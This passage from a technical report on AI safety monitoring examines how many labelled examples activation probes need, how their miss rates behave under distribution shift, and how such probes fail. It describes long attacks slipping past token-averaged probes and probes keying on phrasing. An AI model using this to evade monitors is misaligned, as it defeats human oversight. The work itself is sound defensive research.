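The midpoint errors differ by less than three percentage points, but the miss rates at a strict threshold range from 16.5% to 44.3%. For a monitor that must raise few false alarms, it isn't enough for the Gaussian formula to predict the average error well.

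Mai and Liao checked their conditions on photographs of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, training each classifier on 512 images. For classes 4 and 5 (coats and sandals), the informative factors were highly asymmetric, and accuracy on real images differed sharply from accuracy on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. With square loss, however, classifiers trained on the real images and on the Gaussian data had practically the same accuracy on real test images, as the theory predicts. For classes 3 and 7 (dresses and sneakers), the factors were close to normal, and accuracy on the Gaussian data was much closer to accuracy on real images.

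Some classifiers can perform better when universality breaks down. In a simulation where an informative factor's noise took only two values, logistic loss outperformed square loss, even with the best ridge penalty, because it could exploit the unusual shape of the noise distribution. Logistic loss had no advantage on the Gaussian version of the same data. Most probes use logistic loss, so the LDA formulas may overstate their error when the classes form clusters.

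### Image features and neural collapse

Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, argue that network features are close enough to Gaussian for many linear methods. A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes images by passing Gaussian noise through layers that can stretch distances only by a bounded factor. An image classifier's layers have the same property. The resulting features therefore satisfy a concentration inequality, meaning any smooth measurement of them rarely strays far from its average. Seddik and colleagues use this to prove that the matrix of inner products between examples behaves as it would for a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances.

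Seddik and colleagues tested this on 1,500 generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, using features from three image networks. The eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of the inner-product matrix matched those of the Gaussian mixture, and the match was similar for real photographs. This is good evidence about the features as a whole, but they didn't compare error rates. One informative factor with an oddly shaped distribution, among thousands of factors, hardly changes the eigenvalues, yet the previous table shows how much it can change the miss rate. Language models also start from discrete text, not Gaussian noise, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

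Last-layer features can look even simpler than a Gaussian mixture. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards a single point. The separation Δ measured on the training examples then grows without limit, so the LDA formulas would predict almost no error.

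New examples don't collapse the way training examples do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance on test data and on new tasks. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that collapse and a small test error occur together, but only for well-separated classes. Collapse may not even occur in ordinary training. Hill and colleagues didn't find it on two image and two text benchmarks within the usual number of passes over the data. A service that retrains a network's last layer should therefore estimate Δ from examples the network wasn't trained on.

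### Are language-model activations normal?

Recent results are mixed, partly because the papers measure different things. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that activations entering the feed-forward layers of language models mostly have one peak and a roughly Gaussian shape, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that single neurons' activations on texts about one concept are approximately normal, but its test has a 10% tolerance, which is loose for a monitor that may be allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

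Probes often read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. *RDQ* (2026) reports that residual stream activations fail a test of normality in 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, but it also lists six layers as passing, so one of the counts is wrong. In one failing layer, the distribution had two peaks. With enough data, a normality test detects even tiny deviations, so the number of failures doesn't show how inaccurate the Gaussian formulas would be.

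The shape of the activation distribution can also differ within one model. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and large for heavy tails, in a small language model. It was near zero in the residual stream after the first block but ranged from 29 to 79 inside that block's feed-forward layer. These figures describe how the coordinates are distributed within one activation vector, whereas a monitor's error depends on how one score is distributed across many requests, which may look quite different.

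*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) suggests residual connections as a reason for heavy tails. Multiplying by a dense weight matrix averages many inputs and makes the result more Gaussian. But a residual connection adds the layer's input back unchanged, so any non-Gaussian part survives and can build up from layer to layer.

The most extreme outliers are massive activations, huge values that appear in fixed dimensions, typically at the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to remove them by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel. A probe that averages activations over all tokens may include them, but one that reads only the last token can largely avoid those at the first.

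The formulas depend on a trained probe's scores within each class. None of these measurements covers those scores, so the service has to examine its own.

### Effective dimension

A language model may have 4,000 activations that vary mostly along a few hundred directions. Effective dimension counts the directions that matter, but there are several definitions. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_p be the variances along the principal directions, and let qᵢ be ℓᵢ divided by their sum. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use two measures, which they also divide by the number of variances:

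participation ratio = (Σ ℓᵢ)² / Σ ℓᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal k if k directions share all of the variance equally. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) notes that the participation ratio responds mainly to a few dominant directions, while the effective rank responds mainly to the long tail of weak ones. If 3,999 activations have a variance of 1 and one massive activation has a variance of 40,000, the participation ratio is 1.2, although the probe can still use thousands of directions.

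Neither number can replace p in the formula for plain LDA. Rescaling the activations can make all of the variances equal, and LDA gives the same classifier before and after. It has to estimate the covariance in every direction, however weak. A low effective dimension saves data only if the training method shrinks or discards the weak directions. With a ridge λ, the relevant number is

d(λ) = Σ ℓᵢ / (ℓᵢ + λ)

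The effective dimension is the population version of the trace in the corrected error estimate for regularized LDA. If 100 of the 4,000 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.001, a ridge of 0.1 gives an effective dimension of about 130.

The service could also keep only the 100 strong directions and run plain LDA on them. It can find these directions from unlabelled requests, so the choice of features doesn't depend on the labels and the formula applies with p = 100. The service then needs about 1,500 labelled examples, instead of 59,000, to stay within one percentage point of the best possible error. Using the raw p in the formula can therefore overstate the data requirement by a factor of about 40.

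This saving assumes that the strong directions separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. If they carry only half of Δ² = 9, the best possible error with 100 directions is 14.4%, worse than the 8.2% that LDA reaches with all 4,000 directions and 40,000 examples. Wei and colleagues found that pretrained image features beat random ones because they line up better with the labels, even though their variances fall off less favourably. The service therefore can't work out how many labels it needs from the variances alone.

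Measured effective dimension varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with massive activations, one or two directions can explain 50% to 90% of the variance in middle layers, while in other models it takes hundreds. Chakraborty and colleagues found that both of their measures dipped in the middle layers of all eight models, so effective dimension also depends on the layer.

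Small samples make these numbers unreliable. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that variation almost vanishes beyond 50 to 140 directions in two models with 2,048 and 4,096 activations. But it used only 200 prompts, and 200 vectors can't vary in more than 199 directions around their mean, so the true number could be much higher. A service should measure the variances on many more unlabelled requests than its model has activations.

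### Networks that learn their features

Universality can still hold after a little feature learning. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves this for a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay close to their random starting values. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) shows that universality fails after one large training step, because the step adds a few strong directions that depend on the labels. The paper recovers an exact formula by treating those directions separately and applying the Gaussian result to the rest.

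*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) shows that the Gaussian prediction matches the test error of a simple network early in training. The two then diverge as the network learns from features of the data that means and covariances don't capture. The LDA formulas therefore predict a guard model's error poorly after long fine-tuning.

General bounds don't give a useful estimate of how much data a deep network needs. A uniform-convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error for every classifier of a given type at once, so its size depends on the most flexible one. The general bound in the previous section required 250 million examples for a linear probe, and a network with billions of weights is far more flexible. Other versions depend on the length of the weight vector divided by √n. Wei and colleagues found that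 this ratio grew with more data, loosening the bound, while the actual error fell, even for linear regression on a network's gradient features.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. The developer chooses a distribution P over weights before seeing the labels, and training produces a second distribution Q. If networks drawn from Q make no training errors, then with probability 1 − δ their average true error is at most

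1 − exp( −[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n )

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the distribution over weights from P to Q. With 8,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 5% bound on error requires KL below about 400. At a KL of about 5,500 the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same standard deviation, centred on the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, KL is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. For a 5% bound, fine-tuning could therefore move the weights a total distance of at most 28 standard deviations. The standard deviation also has to be small enough that the noise added to the weights doesn't cause errors.

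A developer can get the same 5% bound on the source error of one finished network if it makes no errors on 59 held-out cases. This test needs no assumption about the weights, and it covers the network that the service will use. Generalization bounds are more useful for explaining why training works than for certifying a monitor.

### Bounds for a shifted target

Some bounds do cover a target that differs from the source. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, mention an early approach that adds a measure of discrepancy between the two distributions. In its usual form,

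target error ≤ source error + D + E

where D is the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two classifiers of the given type disagree. E is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any one classifier of that type can achieve.

Both extra terms make the bound hard to use for a deep network. If the network can tell source requests from target requests, two versions of it can agree on every source request and disagree on every target request, which makes D equal to 1. Long prompts are easy to tell from short ones, so the bound would be useless for the shift in prompt length on which Kramár and colleagues' linear probe failed. The service also can't calculate E without labeled target requests.

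Exact results exist for simpler models. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider linear regression under a covariate shift that changes the covariance of the inputs from Σ to Σ*. If the training labels contain noise of variance σ² and n > p + 1, the expected squared error on the target is

σ² tr(Σ*Σ⁻¹) / (n − p − 1)

Without a shift, the trace equals p. If a shift multiplies the variance by 100 in 40 of 4,000 directions, the trace rises from 4,000 to 7,960 and the error nearly doubles. Adding a given amount of variance raises the error most in directions where the training inputs varied least. Tripuraneni and colleagues derive similar formulas for networks with a random, untrained first layer, and prove that extra width makes these networks more robust to covariate shift.

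Zane (2026), in *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes*, proves bounds on the target error of linear models with enough features to fit their training data exactly. Experiments with small fully connected networks showed similar patterns, but the proofs don't cover those networks. For fine-tuned monitors, measuring the error on target data is more reliable than using these bounds.

### Checks before using the formulas

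The service should first confirm that its features don't depend on the training labels. It should then score 10,000 harmless requests that it didn't use for training, and count those that score more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the count will be about 100, and its standard deviation will be 10. The count would be about 170 in the earlier table's heavy-tailed example and close to zero in the two-cluster example. The service should also check the lower tail of the dangerous class's scores in the same way, but a few dozen examples can reveal only large departures from normality.

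The Gaussian-twin comparison tests training and scoring together. The service estimates each class's mean and covariance, generates Gaussian data from them, and trains the same kind of probe on real and on generated examples. It then tests each probe on new data of the kind it was trained on. If the two errors differ, universality has failed. The estimates need far more examples than the training set contains, because a noisy covariance would produce the wrong Gaussian data. Mai and Liao used every available image of each class to estimate the means and covariances, but trained on only 512.

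For ridge regression, a formula called generalized cross-validation gives a quick check on the effective dimension:

predicted squared error = training squared error / (1 − d̂(λ)/n)²

where d̂(λ) is the effective dimension calculated from the training examples. Wei and colleagues found it accurate for image networks over a wide range of sample sizes and ridge penalties. If it disagrees with the error on held-out examples, duplicates or related examples may have made n too large. The formula predicts squared error on the source, so it can't replace a test of the miss rate.

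The service can also train the probe on a quarter, half and all of its labels, and compare the held-out errors with the formula's predictions. If the error falls much faster than the formula predicts from the raw p, the probe is probably using fewer than p directions.

Scores that are normally distributed in the source may not be in the target. If half of the dangerous requests in July use a new disguise, the distribution of dangerous scores may have two peaks, and the formula for the miss rate would be wrong even with the correct new mean and variance. Unlabelled traffic is enough to check the bulk of the harmless scores, because nearly all traffic is harmless. To check the dangerous scores, the service needs labelled examples from July.

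## How many training examples do safety probes need in practice?

According to the LDA formula, a probe that reads 4,000 activations needs about 59,000 training examples to come within one percentage point of the best possible error. In practice, safety probes often stop improving after a few hundred examples. Much of this gap is real, but some of it comes from how researchers measure improvement. A probe that has stopped improving can still miss most attacks of a new kind.

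### Learning curves for three concepts

A learning curve shows how a classifier's performance changes with the number of training examples. Ankush Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* plots these curves for probes that detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction.

Checkervarty had four language models write labelled conversations and trained linear probes on between 10 and 590 of them, usually with eight random draws at each size. The probes used activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. They were tested on 6,462 conversations in fourteen evaluation sets, each containing a different kind of conversation, such as doctor–patient dialogues or tool-using agents. The table gives the AUROC for each concept, averaged over its evaluation sets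 and the four writer models. It covers the runs in which the writing prompt described the kinds of conversation in those sets. The saturation point is the smallest training size after which no doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Saturation point | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 | 22 |
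| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 | 22 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 | 164 |

The gain from one training size to the next has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, about as large as the cutoff, so a saturation point can easily be off by one size. To use the whole curve, Checkervarty fitted

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of the gain from L to U. A service needs more than m examples. If k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times m, or about 1,500 examples for an instruction probe with m = 164. The estimates are also rough. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten.

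Even so, the number of examples needed clearly depends on the concept. Across 383 curves, the evaluation set accounts for 42–45% of the variance in log m, mostly because different sets belong to different concepts. The writer, the probed model and the prompt together account for less than 10%. The saturation points carry over less well to smaller models. On three models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, ten of eighteen curves were still rising at 590 examples.

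### Breadth and depth

The number of conversation kinds in each evaluation doesn't explain the sevenfold difference in half-gain size, since the instruction probe's evaluation covers six kinds and the other two probes' evaluations cover four each. Checkervarty ran a coverage test to find the cause. For each kind, it compares probes trained on that kind alone, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians for machine-written examples, with medians for real examples in brackets.

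| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 11 (17) |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 (16) | 18 (20) | 117 (75) |
| Share of the gain that remains without the kind | 95% (95%) | 90% (76%) | 67% (51%) |
| AUROC on the other kinds after training on one | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

A probe learns any single kind of example quickly, whatever the concept, but concepts differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals did barely better than chance on the other five kinds of instruction failure, so the training mixture needs enough examples of each kind. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts on machine-written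 examples, and 66% on real ones.

A service can estimate its own need from the transfer AUROC T, the last row of the table. With K kinds, the half-gain size of the whole mixture is roughly that of a single kind multiplied by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R ranges from 1, when one kind is as good as another (T = 1), to K, when nothing transfers (T = 0.5). For instruction following on real examples, R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, so the rule gives 5.1 × 17 = 87 examples, compared with 75 observed. On machine-written examples it gives 33, compared with 117 observed, possibly because conversations by one writer resemble each other more than real ones do.

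Developers often hear advice to favour breadth (more kinds of data) over depth (more examples of each kind). These results support including every kind the service can list. Depth also matters when T is low, because each kind then needs its own examples.

### What the counts leave out

The counts include only the conversations used to set the probe's weights. During training, Checkervarty also scored each probe on a development set of real labelled conversations and used the score to decide when to stop. The development sets came from the same sources as the evaluation sets and had 1,908 conversations for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. A service with only 80 synthetic examples can't decide when to stop training this way.

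A service that has labeled real conversations should probably train on them. The instruction probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 when trained on 300 real conversations from the development set, compared with 0.84 when trained on 590 synthetic ones. For harmful replies, the AUROC was 0.95 with 170 real conversations and 0.89 with 590 synthetic ones. Checkervarty used a synthetic set to decide when to stop training in these runs.

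The curves also plot AUROC, which doesn't determine the miss rate at any threshold. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.98 cuts the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 37% to 28%. If doubling the data produced this improvement, the saturation rule would count it as no gain.

### Examples from the target and examples of only one class

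McKenzie and colleagues also trained high-stakes probes on synthetic conversations, and found that how much data a probe needs depends on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. A plain average did best with small training sets. Probes that weight some tokens more than others needed more data to reach their best AUROC.

They then continued training the probe on a few real conversations from the same sources as their evaluation sets. As few as 32 improved it noticeably. Even with 256 real conversations, a probe first trained on synthetic data did better than one trained on the real data alone. However, half of the 32 conversations were high-stakes. If 0.1% of a service's conversations were high-stakes, its operator would have to read about 16,000 random ones to find 16.

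Harmless examples are much easier to collect than positive ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether many harmless examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. The positives were spam emails in one task and a language model's dishonest answers in the other. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers. The table gives the average change for their five best probe designs.

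| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

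Extra harmless examples help most when positives are very scarce, but they may hurt once the data shift. One reason, the LDA theory suggests, is that they improve estimates of the harmless mean and the covariance in the source data, which may differ in the target data. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but a tenfold or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, apparently because they fitted the language model's style.

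### Short training inputs and long attacks

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, well past the saturation points above. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The linear probe still missed nearly all of the very long attacks.

The cause is that the probe averages its scores over tokens. If 1,000 tokens of a million-token prompt contain the attack, they contribute 0.1% of the average score, and the surrounding computer code contributes the rest. Training on more short examples can't change these proportions. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe that takes the highest score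 over windows of ten tokens missed 3.0% of long attacks after training on short prompts only. The redesigned probe and the attention probe trained with long prompts each flagged about 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that took place over several turns, and the attention probe with long training data missed 29%. The 41 training examples may have been too few or too similar.

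The rates are less certain than Kramár and colleagues' error bars suggest. For probes, the error bars show how much the result would vary with another 100 random starting points, but leave out the uncertainty from a finite test set. Even without that uncertainty, they couldn't rank their three best designs for probes trained on short prompts. The error bars for language-model classifiers cover only the uncertainty from the test set. Nearly all of the published miss rates on long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, so there were probably 231 test cases, although the paper's list of data sets gives 1,718. The redesigned probe's 3.0% miss rate matches 7 misses in 231 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.6%.

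### Probes that learn surface patterns

A probe can also fail because its training data let it succeed for the wrong reason. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each data set. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same data sets. On two other collections of malicious prompts, they caught 0–30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4–43.4% of those in AdvBench, across seven language models and two training sets. They still correctly classified 79–95% of harmless prompts from a new source, so a developer who checked only false alarms would have greatly underestimated the problem.

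Wang and colleagues ran four controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84–100% accuracy on the original data sets. Surface features were therefore enough to do well there.
- GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of malicious prompts and kept their grammar, turning a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts.
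- GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions. The probes now passed 83–100% of them.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

The rephrasing result is the strongest evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, because their classifications changed while the content stayed harmless. But the result may partly reflect GPT-4o's style, which could resemble that of the harmless training prompts. When asked directly, the language models classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly, so they could detect the danger even though the probes didn't.

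These failures may come from the training data more than from probes in general. All malicious training prompts came from one collection and all harmless ones from another, so a probe could score well by detecting which collection a prompt came from. Most of Checkervarty's evaluation sets for harmful replies and all of those for instruction following pair a good and a bad reply to the same user prompt. A probe that detects only the topic scores no better than chance on such pairs.

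### Why probes need fewer examples than the LDA formula predicts

Checkervarty's high-stakes curve for real conversations is the best to compare with the formula, because its training and evaluation examples come from the same sources. Regularization, a large separation, a low effective dimension and easy evaluation sets could explain the gap.

Stopping training early acts as strong regularization. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, its first step for balanced classes follows the difference between the class averages, and the covariance affects the weights only later. Checkervarty's optimiser rescales each weight's step, so this holds only roughly. A rule that uses only the class averages, on p uncorrelated activations with equal variances, has

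AUROC = Φ( Δ² / √(2(Δ² + 4p/n)) )

The table compares this formula and the one for plain LDA with the observed curve. All predictions use a separation of Δ = 2.67. This value and p = 160 reproduce the observed AUROC at 80 and 590 examples, so the other three rows serve as a check.

| Training examples | LDA, 4,000 features | Class averages, 4,000 features | Class averages, 160 features | Observed |
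|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 170 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 590 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Regularization alone therefore closes only part of the gap, and a larger separation doesn't close the rest. With 4,000 features and Δ = 5.3, the class averages would also give an AUROC of 0.90 at 80 examples, but 0.996 at 590, well above the observed 0.96.

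A low effective dimension fits much better. It doesn't require the model to represent danger in only 160 activations. When the variances differ, the formula still holds approximately with Δ measured along the line between the class means and p replaced by

Σ ℓᵢ² / v²

where the ℓᵢ are the variances along the principal directions and v is the variance along that line. If 4,000 directions have equal variance except for that line, where it is five times as large, the result is about 160. The match is still only a description of one curve, averaged over four evaluation sets, with two fitted numbers.

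The formula fails for the other two concepts. Under the formula, the separation between the classes' scores grows at most in proportion to √n. Going from 80 to 300 real examples should therefore increase it by a factor of at most 1.9, but the instruction probe's AUROC implies a factor of 2.3. For harmful replies, the separation grows by a factor of 3.2 from 10 to 30 examples, while the formula's maximum is 1.7. The formula assumes one Gaussian per class, which is a poor fit when a class mixes several kinds of examples and training on one kind helps the probe little with the others.

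The high-stakes evaluation sets also reduce the data needed because they contain only clear cases, which increases Δ. A service with many borderline requests would need more. But the easiness of the sets doesn't explain the differences between concepts, since probes that Checkervarty trained and tested on the evaluation sets themselves, by cross-validation, reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three. Checkervarty also tested 118 properties of the evaluation sets, including measures of separation and the number of principal components, and none predicted the half-gain size better than the concept alone. With only fourteen sets, this search could have missed a moderate effect.

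The rest of the gap comes from the choice of metric. For Δ = 2.67, getting within one percentage point of the best possible error takes about 70,000 examples with plain LDA, 24,000 with class averages on 4,000 features, and 950 on 160 features. At 80 examples the AUROC is already 0.90, but the error at the midpoint threshold is 18%, twice the best possible 9.1%. Developers who care about error rate should therefore plan for closer to a thousand examples than a hundred, even for a concept this easy.

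### Flat curves and new kinds of data

A flat learning curve shows that more examples of the same sort, with the same training method, would barely improve the score on those evaluation sets. The score can still be poor. As the number of source examples grows, the probe's weights and threshold settle at fixed values, and so does its miss rate on a new kind of dangerous request. The curve is equally flat whether that miss rate is 5% or 95%.

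On one of Checkervarty's sets for harmful replies, which consists of chatbot conversations, the AUROC was 0.72 with 80 synthetic examples, 0.74 with 170 and 0.74 with 590. The fitted curve for real examples of that kind approaches at least 0.99, so a developer who saw only the synthetic results could wrongly conclude that the probe had reached its limit. Some of the gap between synthetic and real examples may come from the labels. A language model that audited the set rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they described the user's request instead of the reply, and a probe trained on real examples could learn to label that way too.

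The prompt used to generate training examples can also affect the performance a probe reaches at the end of its learning curve. For six of the evaluation sets, Checkervarty had a language model write five prompts for generating training examples. With 590 examples per prompt, the AUROC on one instruction-following set differed by 0.23 between the best and worst prompts.

A better test is to hold out one kind of attack, train on the others and measure the miss rate on the kind left out. The sample size is then the number of kinds, not the number of conversations. Suppose the probe did well on all four kinds that it hadn't seen in training, and those four were a random sample of the kinds the service will face. By the zero-failure rule, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the probe fails on fewer than 53% of kinds. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 kinds with no failures.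 In practice, new kinds of attack aren't a random sample, because attackers keep using the ones that get through.

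## Can unlabelled traffic reveal the error after a shift?

After a shift, the chat service has its old labelled examples and plenty of new unlabelled traffic. These aren't enough to determine the probe's new error, however much traffic arrives. Suppose 0.1% of July's requests are dangerous requests of the old kinds, and the probe misses 8.2% of them. Another 1% of July's requests are of a kind that never occurred before, and none of these raises an alarm.

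- If the new kind is harmless, the miss rate is 8.2%.
- If the new kind is dangerous, the miss rate is 92%.

The labelled examples from June and the unlabelled requests from July are the same in both cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the classifier can be any function, even someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can work out its target accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y | x) for the target. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar argument for guarantees within each class, such as a bound on the miss rate.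 More unlabelled requests describe the overall traffic more accurately, but they can't show which requests are dangerous.

Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, and the traffic may fit several assumptions equally well. Take the earlier Gaussian probe, with mean scores of −1.5 and 1.5 and a threshold of 0. In June, half of the requests were dangerous. In July, the scores exactly match a mixture of 90% June's harmless scores and 10% June's dangerous scores. This could be label shift or covariate shift in the score, where a request with a given score is as likely to be dangerous as it was in June.

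| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests | 10% | 17.9% |
| Miss rate | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Overall error | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the same kind of Gaussian example and state that the overall error differs between the two cases for every classifier. Here the overall error is the same in both cases, because the classes and the threshold are symmetric. But the miss rate differs by a factor of almost four, so a correct estimate of the overall error can leave the miss rate highly uncertain.

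### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the chance that a given request is dangerous is the same in June and July. The service can therefore reuse its June labels, and only has to change how much each one counts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this the common assumption of methods that estimate performance without new labels. Each example gets the weight

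w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

and the estimated miss rate is the total weight of the missed dangerous examples divided by the total weight of all dangerous examples. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of request in July must have had some chance of occurring in June. The new kind of request in the first example had none, so no reweighting of June's examples can represent it.

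Even with overlap, unequal weights waste labels. If the weights are unrelated to the errors, n weighted examples are about as precise as

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

equally weighted ones. This is the effective sample size. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their mean moves by a distance d. If z is an example's position along the direction of the shift, measured from the old mean, its weight is exp(dz − d²/2). The weights average 1 and their squares average exp(d²), so n_eff is about n·exp(−d²):

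| Shift d, in standard deviations | Effective sample size of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

To estimate a miss rate, all 10,000 labelled examples have to be dangerous ones. At d = 2, an estimated miss rate of 8.2% would have a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±0.5 points before the shift.

A distance of 3 is easy to reach in thousands of dimensions. If each of 4,000 uncorrelated activations moves by a twentieth of a standard deviation, d² is 10 and the effective size of the 10,000-label sample falls below one. The service might not notice, because the effective size it calculates from its weights would be too high. At d = 3, it would usually get a few dozen instead of one, because the average squared weight depends mostly on examples about six standard deviations from the old mean, and a sample of 10,000 almost never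 contains one.

The service could instead base the weights on the probe's score alone. In the earlier example of a large shift in a random direction, the mean score moved by only 0.16 standard deviations, so these weights would keep about 97% of the labels. But using them assumes that the chance of danger at each score is unchanged, which can be false even when the chance of danger for each full request is unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing* describes a compromise that estimates the weights from a few slices of the data, but someone has to know which slices capture the shifts relevant to the model's errors.

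### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f stay the same, so the service only needs the new base rate π, for instance to calculate precision. It can observe the share of requests that raise an alarm, a = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f, and solve for the base rate:

π = (a − f) / (1 − m − f)

This is the two-class version of the method Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018. With more classes, the service inverts the confusion matrix, which records how often each class receives each prediction.

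The base-rate estimate is poor when dangerous requests are rare, because nearly all alarms are then false. The probe that catches 43% of dangerous requests at a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm on 1.042% of traffic when the base rate is 0.1%. If the service measured the false-alarm rate f from 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases, the exact 95% interval for f runs from 0.81% to 1.22%. The base rate could then be anything from zero to 0.54%, even if the catch rate a and the alarm rate m are known exactly. Estimating it to within 0.024 percentage points would take about 3.8 million labelled harmless cases. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) also builds confidence regions from binomial intervals, using one for each entry of the confusion matrix and one for the frequency of each prediction.

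The maximum-likelihood method uses the scores themselves instead of just counting alarms. If s(x) is the probability of danger that the probe assigns to a request and π_S is the base rate in the source, the method chooses the π that maximises the average over target requests of

log[ s(x)·π/π_S + (1 − s(x))·(1 − π)/(1 − π_S) ]

This requires the probe to be calibrated on the source, so that, for example, 80% of source requests with a score of 0.8 are dangerous. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the probe is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. They found that the estimate's mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower than that of matrix inversion, depending on the size of the shift. In a symmetric Gaussian example, they also show that the estimate's error is proportional to both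 the size of the shift and the miscalibration. Suppose a probe reports only two probabilities, 99% and 1%, where 93.3% and 6.7% would be correct. If dangerous requests fall from 50% to 10% of traffic, the method estimates 14.6%.

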